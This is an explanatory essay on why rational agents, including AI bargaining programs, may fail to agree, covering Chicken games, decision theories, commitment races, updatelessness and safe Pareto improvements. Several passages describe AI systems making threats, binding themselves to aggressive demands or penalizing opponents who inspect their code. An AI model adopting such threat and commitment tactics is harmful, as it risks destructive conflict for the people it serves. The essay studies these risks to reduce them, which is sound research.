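Suppose there are no programs and no letter, and Ann and Bob choose simultaneously. If Ann thinks Bob will yield with probability *q*, daring is worth 80*q* to her and yielding is worth 50*q* + 20(1 − *q*), so daring is better if *q* is above 0.4. As in the earlier game of Chicken, they clash if both are confident enough that the other will yield. In this game, a clash leaves them both with nothing.

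A worse crash makes daring less attractive. If each of them lost 100 units in a crash, Ann would dare only if she thought Bob was at least 80% likely to yield. But a worse crash also gives her more reason to expect him to yield, so both may still dare.

In game theory, a standard way to make their expectations consistent is for each to dare at random 60% of the time and yield 40% of the time. Neither can then do better by changing strategy alone. They crash 36% of the time and average 32 units each, compared with 50 each if both yielded.

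Gibbard (1992) explains in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* why equilibria like this one are odd. If Ann expects Bob to dare 60% of the time, daring and yielding are worth the same to her, so she has no reason to use exactly those odds. Gibbard suggests that the correct theory of rationality might allow more than one choice. Bob could then know Ann's situation, her rationality and the correct theory, and still not know what she would do. If Gibbard is right, agreeing on a decision theory would not be enough for Ann and Bob to predict each other.

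### Whether one's choice is evidence about the other's

Gibbard distinguishes two versions of the claim that, in a game between rational players, Bob will have expected whatever Ann decides. Ann can reasonably believe that if she is in fact going to dare, Bob already expects it, because both of them can work out what is rational. But she can't reasonably believe that if she were to dare, Bob would have expected it. Yielding may be the rational choice, in which case Bob expects her to yield and would be surprised if she dared.

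Gibbard compares this to an arithmetic test in which he has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by ticking the correct total. He is good at sums, so if he is going to tick $130, that is probably the right answer. But it would be foolish to tick $130 because it is the largest amount on the list. A driver makes the same mistake if he picks the action he would most like his opponent to have foreseen. He will drive straight on, and if both drivers follow this rule, they will crash.

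Under evidential decision theory, Ann's best choice depends on what she thinks that choice is evidence of. If Bob is predicting her choice, her daring is evidence that he yielded, as in the case of the letter. But if he is choosing at the same time and thinks much as she does, her daring is evidence that he will dare too. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance they will choose the same way. Daring is then worth 0.1 × 80 = 8 units and yielding is worth 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47, so she yields.

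Two evidential theorists will cooperate if each sees the other as a similar thinker, and fight if each believes the other has predicted them. In the second case they fail despite sharing a decision theory, because they model the situation badly. Better prediction can't always solve this, because sometimes two agents can't both predict each other. Gibbard imagines two robots playing ampeh, a jumping game from Ghana in which one player tries to land on the same foot as the other and the other tries to avoid a match. Even if each robot can read the other's program, at least one of them must fail to predict the other in time.

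*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* doubts that choices often provide such evidence in everyday bargaining. Suppose Bob can tell from Ann's face how determined she is. Her determination affects both his decision and hers, so their decisions are correlated. But once she knows how determined she feels, daring tells her little more about what he saw. She may still influence him by practising a determined expression, but a causal theorist would do that too. If this is right, causal and evidential theorists will usually agree about what to do in a negotiation, and most of the serious disputes will be about threats and commitments.

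### Threats, and reasons not to look

Suppose Bob would get 50 units without threatening Ann, but he can also commit to daring and tell her so. The threat is worthwhile to him if he thinks she is more than 62.5% likely to give in. If Ann is updateless and would have done best with a reputation for refusing, she will refuse. This deters Bob only if he has good evidence that she follows updateless decision theory. If he wrongly takes her for a causal decision theorist, he will make the threat, she will refuse, and both will get nothing.

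*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* suggests that such evidence may be hard to provide. Most agents update on what they learn in nearly all situations, so others may reasonably doubt that Ann would ignore the facts in this one. It also argues that a causal theorist can do as well as an updateless agent by committing in advance to refuse threats, because the commitment causes Bob not to make them. If Ann fails to commit in time, she gives in if she is a causal theorist but refuses if she is updateless, even though refusing can no longer influence Bob.

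Ann's decision theory also affects whether she wants to know what Bob has done. A causal Ann who gives a 30% chance that his sealed letter commits him to yielding expects 29 units if she leaves it closed. She expects 38 if she reads it, because she can then dare if he has yielded and yield if he has dared, so she prefers to read it. An evidential Ann expects 72 units if she leaves it closed, but only 26 if she is going to read it and Bob foresaw this, because he will usually have dared and she will usually yield. She would therefore give up some units to avoid reading it.

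If Ann follows causal decision theory, she may have the same preference before Bob writes the letter. If he is still deciding and can tell whether she will read it, her reading gives him a reason to dare.

### Crawford's impasse and commitment races

In the house sale that Schelling described, buyer and seller could each commit to a price before hearing from the other. The economist Vincent Crawford formalized this idea in 1982. In his model, each bargainer decides whether to try to commit to a demand, then privately learns how much they would lose by backing down and decides whether to do so. If their demands are incompatible and neither backs down, they reach an impasse. Crawford showed that this can happen even when both bargainers are rational.

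A simplified version with the Chicken payoffs shows why. Suppose each attempt to commit has a 50% chance of succeeding. If only one player succeeds, that player gets 80 and the other gets 20. If neither succeeds, they get 50 each, and if both do, they get nothing. The table gives their average payoffs, with Ann's first.

| | Bob tries to commit | Bob doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| Ann tries to commit | 37.5, 37.5 | 65, 35 |
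| Ann doesn't try | 35, 65 | 50, 50 |

Ann and Bob each do better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try, and a quarter of the time they get nothing. Both would prefer an agreement not to try, but each would gain by breaking it. Making commitments more reliable could make them safer. If every attempt succeeded, Ann would hold back whenever she expected Bob to try, because trying would mean certain conflict. With these payoffs, if attempts succeed more than 60% of the time, she prefers to hold back when Bob is sure to try.

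In Crawford's model, the bargainers commit at the same time. If one can commit first and let the other know, committing quickly becomes an advantage. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called the resulting competition a commitment race. He wrote that "the first one to throw out their steering wheel wins" in a game of Chicken between two agents who care only about results.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, quote an argument that some agents have two conflicting motives. They want to commit early, so that others who learn of the commitment will adapt to it, but they also want to learn and think more before doing anything drastic. The first motive may lead them to commit while they still understand little about the situation. For example, an early AI system might commit to a demand before it has thought of its opponent's idea of fairness.

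A commitment race can also happen without anyone moving early in the ordinary sense. If Bob can work out today what Ann will decide tomorrow, his decision depends on hers as if she had gone first. Researchers say that her decision comes earlier in logical time. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this extension of commitment races among the unsolved problems that updateless decision theory has raised. A bargainer who wants to go first in this sense has to be easy to predict, and a simple decision made with little thought is easier to predict than a subtle one. Ann may therefore have a reason to avoid thinking about Bob's incentives, in case she concludes that he will dare and then feels bound to yield.

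### Updatelessness as a cure

Updatelessness seems to remove the need to commit early. Ann can wait until a threat arrives, work out what response she would have wanted to commit to in advance, and do that, so she doesn't have to foresee every threat. She can take as long as she likes to think, and so avoid the foolish commitments that agents may make when racing to commit first. Yudkowsky has argued that such an agent has no reason to fear information, because she will respond to whatever she learns as her earlier self would have wanted.

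Macé and colleagues agree that an agent known to be updateless has an advantage over one that updates. The difficulty arises when two updateless agents meet. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob will adapt to her policy and a 40% chance that he will dare whatever she does. If her policy is to dare regardless, she gets 80 if he adapts and nothing if he doesn't, for an average of 48. If her policy is to yield when he dares, she gets 20 in either case, because a Bob who adapts to that policy will also dare. She therefore dares regardless, and Bob does the same if he has the same beliefs about her.

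If Ann and Bob are both updateless and have committed to incompatible demands, they get nothing, even if each learns what the other has done while there is still time to yield. Two agents who update would do better, because whoever found out that the other had committed would give way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* concludes that two updateless agents are in effect back to playing Chicken simultaneously. Updatelessness can prevent commitments that Ann would regret because she had overlooked something, but it doesn't prevent her from deliberately ignoring Bob's demand.

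The decision theory researcher Abram Demski was at first more hopeful. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) explores a compromise in which an agent thinks briefly, chooses a policy, and only then thinks further. If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs are poor, but if it waits too long, it may learn something it would have done better to ignore. Demski later concluded that this approach did not solve the problem of several agents interacting. Two such agents would each try to settle their policy before the other, competing to decide with the least information.

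### When an agent thinks of something new

An updateless agent also needs a way to handle possibilities that its prior left out. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which a player like Ann faces a perfect predictor. Her payoff is 0 if she wins, -1 if she backs down and -10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor dares only if he foresees that she will back down, but there may also be predictors who always dare.

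| Ann's policy | Ordinary predictor | Predictor who always dares |
|---|---|---|
| Dare regardless | 0 | −10 |
| Yield if he dares | −1 | −1 |

Suppose it has never occurred to Ann that some predictors dare whatever she does. She plans to dare regardless and expects to win. When the predictor dares, she realises that such predictors may exist. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her plan, but if she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to such predictors at the start and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. Yielding is better if the probability is above one tenth.

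She asks only what prior probability she should have given to his being a predictor who always dares, and she doesn't treat his daring as evidence about this. If she did, she would become almost certain that he always dares, because an ordinary predictor would have foreseen her plan and yielded. If she decides that the prior should have been 5%, she keeps daring even though she has just seen him dare, but if she decides on 50%, she yields.

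This approach requires a way to set priors over new possibilities. Macé and colleagues mention giving every possibility the same probability, which they consider unrealistic, or asking what evolutionary pressures might have produced such opponents. Another proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. It doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get, and some philosophers object that a new idea can change the relative probabilities of the old ones.

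Open-mindedness can also let others exploit Ann. If an ordinary predictor knows that she will yield once she thinks of people who always dare, he can dare in order to make her think of them. Macé and colleagues define a more cautious version, in which she keeps her old policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit her in this way. This protects her from the ordinary predictor but makes her crash into the one who always dares. They show that no version can always avoid exploitation while also following the policy that looks best from the revised prior, and they prefer to accept some exploitation.

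Kokotajlo replied that this brings back the commitment race. If agents revise their priors when something surprises them, others will try to surprise them. Bob can adopt a wild commitment that Ann has never considered, expecting her to conclude that she should have planned for it and then give in. Clifton answered that Bob can only make Ann aware of possibilities she would have wanted to know about from the start, and that she would have yielded anyway if she had known about them.

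Clifton's answer explains why Ann needn't regret being open-minded, but it doesn't remove Bob's incentive to make extreme commitments. Bob's incentive is weaker if Ann has already considered people like him, because his commitment then leaves her prior unchanged. Kokotajlo accepted that someone's prior is probably harder to influence than their current beliefs, and said he would want to see how much of the problem this solves.

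He also questioned whether Ann can work out what a wiser version of her past self would have committed to. If that past self knows everything she has since learned about how often others make threats, it may tell her to give in, and others will then bully her. If it knows too little, it may tell her to keep a commitment she now sees is foolish.

### Learning which prior to trust

Martín Soto, who worked on these questions with Demski, sees a more basic trade-off. The more Ann's behaviour depends on what she learns, the better she can adapt, but the more others can influence her by controlling what she learns. She can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what she had learned. Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent needn't avoid information, but argues that the agent must still use its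 prior to decide which information to let affect its behaviour. Agents with different priors will decide this differently and may clash.

Soto thinks that open-mindedness helps agents choose among partial commitments but doesn't remove the trade-off. His argument doesn't imply that agents will usually clash. In practice, most information may be safe to act on, and agents may recognise this before they commit to anything dangerous.

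In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski argues that agents should revise their priors. His main example is a variant of counterfactual mugging, a standard puzzle about updatelessness. A perfectly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin once. If it lands tails, Omega asks Ann for $100 every week. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000 for every week in which she would have paid had it landed tails. Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 a week. So if the coin lands tails, an updateless Ann pays every week forever. By the hundredth week, she has paid $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that never happened, and many people would start to doubt that this was wise.

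Demski's other example shows that an updateless agent may fail even at the problems it was designed to solve. Suppose Ann's prior gives a 50% chance to a world ruled by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. If the reward is large enough, she will refuse to pay Omega on Earth, where there are no lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world, but a broad prior will contain many strange possibilities like this one. Demski therefore considers a rule under which an agent eventually updates on every fact, but slowly enough that it can still be updateless about recent ones. He doesn't claim that rationality requires this rule.

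An obvious objection is that updating will sometimes make Ann do worse as judged by her own prior, so she has a reason to make herself updateless. Demski replies that this assumes her prior deserves her trust. Suppose we build an AI system to act on human beliefs, but can only narrow those beliefs down to two candidate priors. If the system could find out which one is correct, we would want it to do so and use that prior, rather than forever follow the policy that looked best when both seemed equally likely. Demski thinks people are in much the same position with their own priors.

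This is a good reason for Ann not to treat her first prior as final, but it helps her less against Bob. If she eventually updates on every fact, that will include his commitment to dare. A threat she would refuse today might then succeed if he can keep it in place long enough.

Demski also discusses a suggestion that the possibilities within a prior should bargain with each other over what the agent does, much as Ann's moral views did earlier. A possibility that demanded too much, such as the world of lizards, would have limited influence. He admits the idea is only a sketch. It doesn't directly explain why Ann should ever pay Omega, because the outcome in which she pays gets nothing in return.

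Careful reflection on priors could still help Ann and Bob if it led them to similar ones, since each could then better predict what the other would do. But similar priors wouldn't necessarily prevent a fight. Ann and Bob both got nothing when each thought there was a 60% chance that the other would adapt. They would avoid this if they both expected Ann to dare and Bob to yield, or both expected the reverse. Either expectation would be correct if they shared it, but Ann would be better off with the first and Bob with the second.

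## Whether greater skill would remove the problem

Ann and Bob would avoid a fight if they expected the same thing of each other, and better reasoning might bring their expectations together. People disagree about whether it always would, and their disagreement is easier to follow if we separate three claims.

- Some pairs of agents can't reach agreement, however able they are.
- Agents can reach agreement, but no level of skill guarantees that they will.
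- Agents fail to agree only because someone makes a mistake that a more skilful agent would have corrected.

Fearon showed that there is usually a deal both sides prefer to fighting, and Ann and Bob could always happen to make compatible demands, so hardly anyone claims that agreement is impossible. The serious disagreement is between people who blame bargaining failures on correctable mistakes and people who think some risk of failure would remain without those mistakes. Both groups could accept that very able agents would rarely fight.

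What counts as a mistake isn't always obvious. If Bob dares in the game of Chicken because he thinks Ann is 60% likely to yield, and she dares too, he may just have been unlucky. He made a correctable mistake only if, with better reasoning from the same evidence, he would have put the chance that Ann would yield below 40%, where yielding becomes his better choice.

### The case for skill

Skilled agents would have several advantages over the states and litigants that end up fighting. They would see that a fight wastes what both sides want. If they were programs, each could read the other's code, so they wouldn't have to take promises on trust. They would foresee how others respond to threats. And if they all reasoned well from similar evidence, they would often reach the same conclusions, including about how to treat each other.

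Yudkowsky developed an alternative to causal decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew each other well would have to cheat each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He similarly thinks commitment races occur only among agents who respond foolishly to anyone who seems committed. If everyone refused unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable, nobody would gain by being the first to make one. In a reply to Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he added that learning something could hurt a rational agent only if some perverse agent punished it for learning, and that the punisher would also lose. But he accepts that there is a basic structural problem here that he doesn't know how to solve.

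Another reader of the essay asked why very capable programs couldn't perform a logical handshake, in which each program predicts the other and carries out its part of a joint plan if it is confident enough that the other will do the same. If the plan is for both to yield, Ann's program can't secretly dare and still expect Bob's to yield, because his program would have predicted this and dropped the plan.

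The reader who proposed the handshake accepted that it requires the programs to have compatible ideas of which plan is best. Soto worries that it also requires each program to think carefully about what the other will do, which a program may avoid if it fears losing bargaining power. He still considers handshakes one of the likelier routes to agreement, and they would work if the programs began by thinking it fairly safe to study each other. He doubts only that most superintelligences are more than 80% likely to find such coordination easy.

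The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the ability to solve these problems is "largely orthogonal" to bargaining skill. Two negotiators who excel at finding deals that others miss, reading opponents and arguing persuasively can still start with different rules for dividing the gains, or with different priors about which threats are bluffs.

Soto gives another reason to doubt that intelligence would be enough. As a program gets better at the board game Go, humans become easier for it to beat, but copies of itself don't, because they improve too. He thinks bargaining is more like playing a copy. Smarter agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to get a little more for themselves. The analogy is imperfect, since one player's win at Go is the other's loss, while both bargainers lose from a fight. Soto accepts that the ability to cooperate might grow faster than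 the ability to cheat, but says this needs its own argument.

### The argument for a limit

The argument that skill can't guarantee agreement has four premises.

1. The parties rank the efficient deals differently.
2. Reason doesn't single out one rule for choosing among those deals.
3. Each party may gain by committing itself before it learns what the other has committed to.
4. The evidence doesn't determine what each should believe about the other's strategy.

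If all four are true, Ann and Bob can each make a reasonable commitment, and their commitments can still be incompatible. That doesn't mean they will be, or that failure would be common.

It is hard to deny that the parties rank the deals differently, because otherwise they would have no bargaining problem. Tossing a coin or building a single agent to serve them both would not remove the difference, because they would have to agree on the coin's odds or the weight the agent gives each of them, and they would rank those options differently too.

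The claim that reason doesn't single out a rule is more controversial. Able agents might look together for the correct axioms, or at least for axioms that both find acceptable. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes this possibility seriously, but replies that nothing ensures that AI development will favour systems that reason this way. Even willing agents would still face a choice between Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the egalitarian rule, each of which violates an axiom that one of the others satisfies. Further thought would help Ann and Bob understand that choice, but wouldn't necessarily settle it.

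Theorists have often assumed that Ann can work out what a rational Bob will do by imagining herself in his position. In 1984 the economist David Pearce pointed out that this takes for granted that Bob has only one rational choice. If he has several, Ann may reason perfectly well and still prepare for the wrong one.

### Agreeing on how to agree

If Ann and Bob favour different rules, they could negotiate over which rule to use. The Center on Long-Term Risk objects that every rule favours one of them, so choosing a rule is another bargaining problem. Choosing a rule for choosing rules would be a third, and so on.

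The game theorist Eric van Damme described a way to stop this regress in 1986. In his procedure, each party names a bargaining solution. If the two solutions pick different deals, neither party may get more than their own solution gave them. The parties then apply both solutions to the remaining deals, and repeat the process until the results converge.

We can try this on the earlier bargain, in which Ann gets one point from each of 100 units and Bob gets half a point from each, up to 40 points. Suppose Ann names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and Bob names Nash's.

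| Round | Ann's rule gives (Ann, Bob) | Bob's rule gives (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6, 22.2 | 50, 25 |
| 2 | 52.6, 23.7 | 50, 25 |
| 3 | 51.3, 24.4 | 50, 25 |
| 4 | 50.6, 24.7 | 50, 25 |

After the first round, Ann's maximum has dropped from 100 points to 55.6, and Bob can get at most 25. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both the same fraction of their maximum, so Ann's share falls. Nash's rule still selects the same deal, because removing deals it wouldn't have selected doesn't change its result. The results therefore move towards Nash's deal. Van Damme proved that, for a certain class of rules, each party does best by naming Nash's rule, so they end up with Nash's deal even if they began with different ideas of fairness.

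His result shows that the regress can end, but only for parties who accept the procedure and keep to that class of rules. The class excludes the egalitarian rule because that rule depends on the scale used to measure payoffs. If Bob could name it while Ann named the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, her share would shrink round by round to 33.3 points. If she named Nash's rule instead, the limits would not change either rule's division, and the procedure would stall with 50 points claimed for her and 33.3 for him, more than the resource can supply.

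They could also use a different procedure, such as taking the midpoint between the deals they name. If Ann names the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal and Bob the egalitarian one, she gets 44.4 points and he gets 27.8. Bob prefers this to the 25 points he would get under van Damme's procedure, and Ann prefers van Damme's procedure, so they again have to bargain, this time over which procedure to use. The regress is less worrying if the stakes shrink at each level, since parties arguing over a fraction of a point may give way, but nothing guarantees that the stakes will shrink.

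### Three ways to avoid a clash

Ann and Bob would not need to agree on a rule if one of them could adapt to whatever the other demanded. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a setting where this should be easy. Each agent chooses a program to bargain for it and can decide beforehand what to find out about the other's program. The model leaves out private information and assumes that every commitment is fully credible, so neither of Fearon's two main causes of war applies. Its author, Anthony DiGiovanni, has considered three ways Bob could avoid a clash in this setting and argued that each can fail.

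Bob could look at Ann's program before choosing his own. Suppose they are dividing 100 units and each gets 10 if their demands clash. If Ann's program demands 50, Bob can demand the other 50. But Ann can add a clause that demands 80 from anyone who looked first, perhaps because she thinks people who look probably intend to adapt. Bob then gets only 20 if he looks. If he commits to demanding 60 without looking, he gets 60 if her program demands 40 or less, and 10 otherwise. He therefore does better by not looking if he thinks her program is more than 20% likely to demand 40 or less. Without the clause, looking would get him 50, so he would have to be more than 80% confident of this.

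Ann may not need a clause. If she can see when Bob opens the file, she can wait until he does and then bind herself to a high demand.

Ann could promise not to penalize people for looking at her program, but Bob would have to check the promise, and looking at the program might itself harm him. A trusted third party could inspect the program and tell him only whether it contains a clause that penalizes looking. Ann would have a reason to cooperate with the inspection if she thought the possibility of such a clause might scare Bob into committing without looking, and less reason if she expected him to look anyway.

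Bob could instead choose a program that lowers its demand to avoid a clash. Suppose it asks for 60 but drops to 30 if Ann's program won't accept 60. Ann's program can read this and ask for 70, so Bob gets 30. He meant to concede only when they would otherwise clash, but he now also concedes when Ann would have let him have 60. If he thinks a rigid demand for 60 has more than a 40% chance of success, he expects to do better by making it. If Ann thinks the same way, both choose rigid programs and get 10 each.

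The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests several ways an AI system like Bob's program might come to refuse an offer even when the alternative is a fight. Its training might have rewarded refusing unfair offers, as evolution may have done with people, or it might have learned to imitate people who refuse them. Its developers might also have committed it to refuse as part of a commitment race.

Real opponents can often fight a little, learn from it and resume negotiating, which is an important difference between most disputes and a single game of Chicken. But very destructive weapons may destroy too much for talks to resume, and a commitment that nobody can revoke would still be in force if they did.

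Finally, Bob could rely on the similarity between his reasoning and Ann's. If they decide in the same way, his choice of a fair demand is evidence that she will make one too, and on some theories it brings her choice about. The similarity wouldn't have to be perfect. In the game of Chicken where both players get 50 if they both yield, an evidential decision theorist will yield if she thinks the other player is more than about 55% likely to make the same choice as her.

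But this requires agents to share a whole decision procedure, the entire process by which they reach a choice, and not just a decision theory. Ann and Bob may both follow evidential decision theory and still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. Able agents may fall into several groups whose members are similar enough to predict one another but not outsiders.

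*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that bargaining differs from the many kinds of problem where able agents tend to converge on the best method, because the best way to bargain depends on whom one meets. Suppose one program learns to play Chicken against opponents who yield 70% of the time, and another against opponents who yield 20% of the time. The first does best by daring and the second by yielding. If two programs trained like the first meet, they crash, although each learned the best policy for the opponents it trained against.

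A review by Matsumoto and Hwang, which the Center on Long-Term Risk cites, found that in most studies people cooperated less with people from other cultures than with people from their own. This is only weak evidence that incompatible bargaining habits reduce cooperation, because distrust of strangers could also explain the result.

### Whether able agents would share a decision theory

A shared decision theory would still help Ann and Bob predict each other. Some writers expect capable agents to converge on an evidential or updateless theory because agents who follow such theories end up richer, as people who take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem usually do.

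*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* replies that a causal decision theorist who expects to face Newcomb's problem can commit in advance to taking only the opaque box, just as she can commit to refusing threats. Agents may therefore benefit from becoming the kind of agent that others treat well, without accepting a theory that tells them to act this way even when nobody could have observed their commitment.

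If Ann, a causal decision theorist, could rewrite her own way of deciding, she would make herself refuse threats from people who can see the change. But rewriting herself today can't affect what Bob predicted yesterday, so she would have no causal reason to change how she responds to a threat based on that prediction. Someone who began with an updateless theory would refuse both kinds of threat. Ann and the updateless theorist can therefore both reflect carefully, improve by their own standards, and still disagree about some threats.

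Some training methods favour the causal answer. Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, a common kind of reinforcement learning can settle only on policies that still look best to an agent already following them. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking both boxes. Suppose, for example, that the program sometimes tries an action at random. The predictor can't foresee these trials, so whenever the program happens to take both boxes, it gets $1,000 more than the opaque box alone would have given it. It learns that taking both pays better, and the predictor then learns to leave the opaque box empty.

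The evidence from language models is different. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some questions have an answer that all decision theorists accept, and others concern points on which theorists disagree. The models' attitudes varied considerably, but models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to favour evidential decision theory more.

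This is some evidence that greater ability leads agents towards one theory. But the models learned from much the same human writing, so the more able ones may just have absorbed its arguments more fully. The tests also used models far less capable than those of 2026, and a system's opinion about Newcomb's problem may be a poor guide to how it would negotiate.

There is also no neutral test of which decision theory is best. If we judge agents by how well their policies are expected to do given their prior beliefs, updateless decision theory comes out best, because that is what it tells agents to maximise. A causal decision theorist would reject the test. Skilled agents could still converge on one theory for other reasons, such as similar training, but not because of evidence that all of them had to accept.

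### What experience can teach

Even if Ann and Bob reason differently, they might learn to predict each other. The best-known argument for this is in Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), which considers players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs and starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, which is a complete plan for what to do after every possible course of events. They update these beliefs by Bayes' rule and always play a best reply to them.

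Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players will eventually predict each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone. Beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other player is really using.

A grain of truth can grow into near certainty. Suppose Ann gives a 1% chance to Bob's true strategy, which always predicts his next move correctly, and a 99% chance to the rival theory that each move is a coin toss. Every round doubles the odds in favour of the true strategy, so after 14 rounds she is more than 99% sure of it.

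Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is a serious reply to the claim that evidence doesn't determine beliefs. If Ann and Bob have many small disputes, and their initial beliefs aren't too far apart, they may learn enough to avoid a large one. But the theorem requires unlimited rounds, and the players learn partly from their clashes. In a long but finite game, its condition on beliefs doesn't guarantee even an approximate equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't show that two agents can avoid a first serious clash that would destroy them both.

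Repeated play also gives Ann and Bob a reason to fight. Two friends who expect to attend many concerts together may accept a few evenings apart if each hopes that the other will eventually give way. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses this example to explain why repeating a bargain doesn't ensure that it goes well. When the players reach an equilibrium, it may give 80 units to Ann every time, to Bob every time, or to each in turn.

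The grain of truth is also harder to get than it sounds. If Ann is learning how often a coin lands heads, she can start with a broad range of possibilities, and her predictions will become accurate even if none of those possibilities is exactly right. Her beliefs don't affect the coin, but Bob's behaviour depends on what he believes about her, which in turn depends on what she does.

In 1997 the economist John Nachbar showed that in a large class of repeated games, if both players can learn to predict the same fairly wide range of strategies, the best reply to their beliefs lies outside that range. Roughly, suppose Ann and Bob are playing ampeh, and each can learn any pattern of moves up to a certain level of complexity. To take advantage of Bob, Ann has to predict his pattern and respond to it, which can make her own pattern too complex for him to learn. Bob's pattern can become too complex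 for Ann in the same way. A rational player may therefore do something that an equally able opponent had ruled out.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, found a similar difficulty when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose Ann predicts Bob's next move and changes her behaviour to exploit it. Bob notices and changes his own, which makes her prediction wrong. In some games, this keeps happening, so the probabilities that players assign to each other's actions are far from the true ones a positive fraction of the time. Foster and Young proved that no learning rule avoids this in those games, even for perfectly rational players.

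The theorem is about players who learn only by watching each other's actions. Agents who can read each other's code have much better evidence, and reading code may be the most promising way for greater skill to help. But they would have to be willing to read it before committing, and Bob may have a reason not to.

Agents who don't read each other's code must rely on past behaviour, which is hard to apply to a new and much more serious dispute. Bob may have given way in a hundred small bargains because little was at stake, because a court would have punished him for fighting, or because he held beliefs about others that he has since revised. Ann could reasonably conclude that he will give way again, or that his patience has run out. Agents much cleverer than Ann would draw more precise conclusions from the same record, but they might still disagree about how likely each explanation is.

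People often depart from equilibrium even in simple games, and choosing among programs that respond to each other is far more complicated. This counts against the possibility that theory is too pessimistic here and that people reach equilibrium in practice.

### What skill does remove

None of this makes skill unimportant. Many of the failures described so far would become rarer among more able agents:

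- They would make better estimates of who would win a fight, and would more often find ways to prove what they know.
- They would be better at writing conditional commitments, which solve problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- They would find more trades based on their different values, and more bets that could replace a fight.
- They would think of more possibilities before committing, including the other side's idea of fairness.

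The remaining risk comes mainly from agents who understand the danger of an early or aggressive commitment and accept it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also by DiGiovanni, does not expect such commitments to be normal, and expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are usually safer because more kinds of agent will accept them. Suppose 95% of the agents Bob might meet would accept an even split, which gives him 50 units, and a clash leaves him with 10. Demanding 50 is then worth 48 units to him on average. Demanding 70 is better only if more than about 63% of the agents would accept.

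An agent that minds conflict less needs less confidence that the other side will give way before it makes a high demand. If a clash were worth 30 to Bob, asking for 70 would be better once about 48% of his counterparts would give way. Humans may be a poor guide to how common such agents would be, since evolution seems to have given us a taste for even splits that an AI system need not share.

Kokotajlo, who named the commitment race, is also fairly optimistic. He thinks that if AI systems were only as good as people at handling such races, they would most likely talk, squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually form a stable society. He expects them to be better at it than people. Many would have acquired defences against bullying during their development, and bullying becomes less effective as more agents resist it. He still considers the risk high enough to make it one of his main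 priorities.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, is less hopeful. He has worked on the problem since 2009 without much progress, and isn't sure that it has a good solution even in theory. He points out that people often give in to threats, including empty ones, and that AI systems which learn from people might bargain no better.

Agents may also have to make dangerous commitments long before they become as capable as the optimistic argument assumes. An early AI system could be excellent at science and engineering but naive about commitment races, because little in its training would resemble them. Its developers could also bind it to a demand, or give it a fixed idea of fairness, before they understood the consequences. Its more capable successors might be unable to undo the mistake, even though they would know exactly what had gone wrong.

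## Commitments that make failure cheaper without settling who is right

Even if skill can't rule out a clash, Ann and Bob can still try to make one less destructive. Suppose Ann's program demands 50 of the 100 units and Bob's demands 80. The war that follows leaves each of them with 10 units on average. Both would prefer a failure that destroys less, even if each blames the other's demand for it.

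A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes the rough idea as reducing the harm from conflict while committing to bargain as if that harm were unchanged.

The formal definition uses programs, meaning commitments whose behaviour can depend on what the other party has committed to. Let *p* be a pair of original programs, one for each party, and let *P* be a set of such pairs. A transformation *f* replaces each pair *p* with a new pair *f*(*p*). If *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> are the payoffs to Ann and Bob, *f* is an SPI on *P* if, for every *p* in *P*,

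*u*<sub>A</sub>(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*<sub>A</sub>(*p*) and *u*<sub>B</sub>(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*<sub>B</sub>(*p*)

Changing nothing satisfies this definition, so the useful SPIs are those that make someone strictly better off for at least some pairs. The guarantee covers only the pairs in *P*, so a larger *P* makes it stronger.

### Why this is not a compromise

Suppose Ann and Bob haven't yet chosen their programs, and a mediator proposes splitting the difference between their likely demands, giving Ann 35 units and Bob 65. Whether this is an improvement depends on what would happen without the mediator. If Bob thinks Ann is 90% likely to back down and accept 20, he expects 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73 units without the compromise. If Ann thinks Bob is 90% likely to back down and accept 50, she expects 46. Both will reject the compromise, and no other split of 100 units can satisfy them, because together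 they expect 119.

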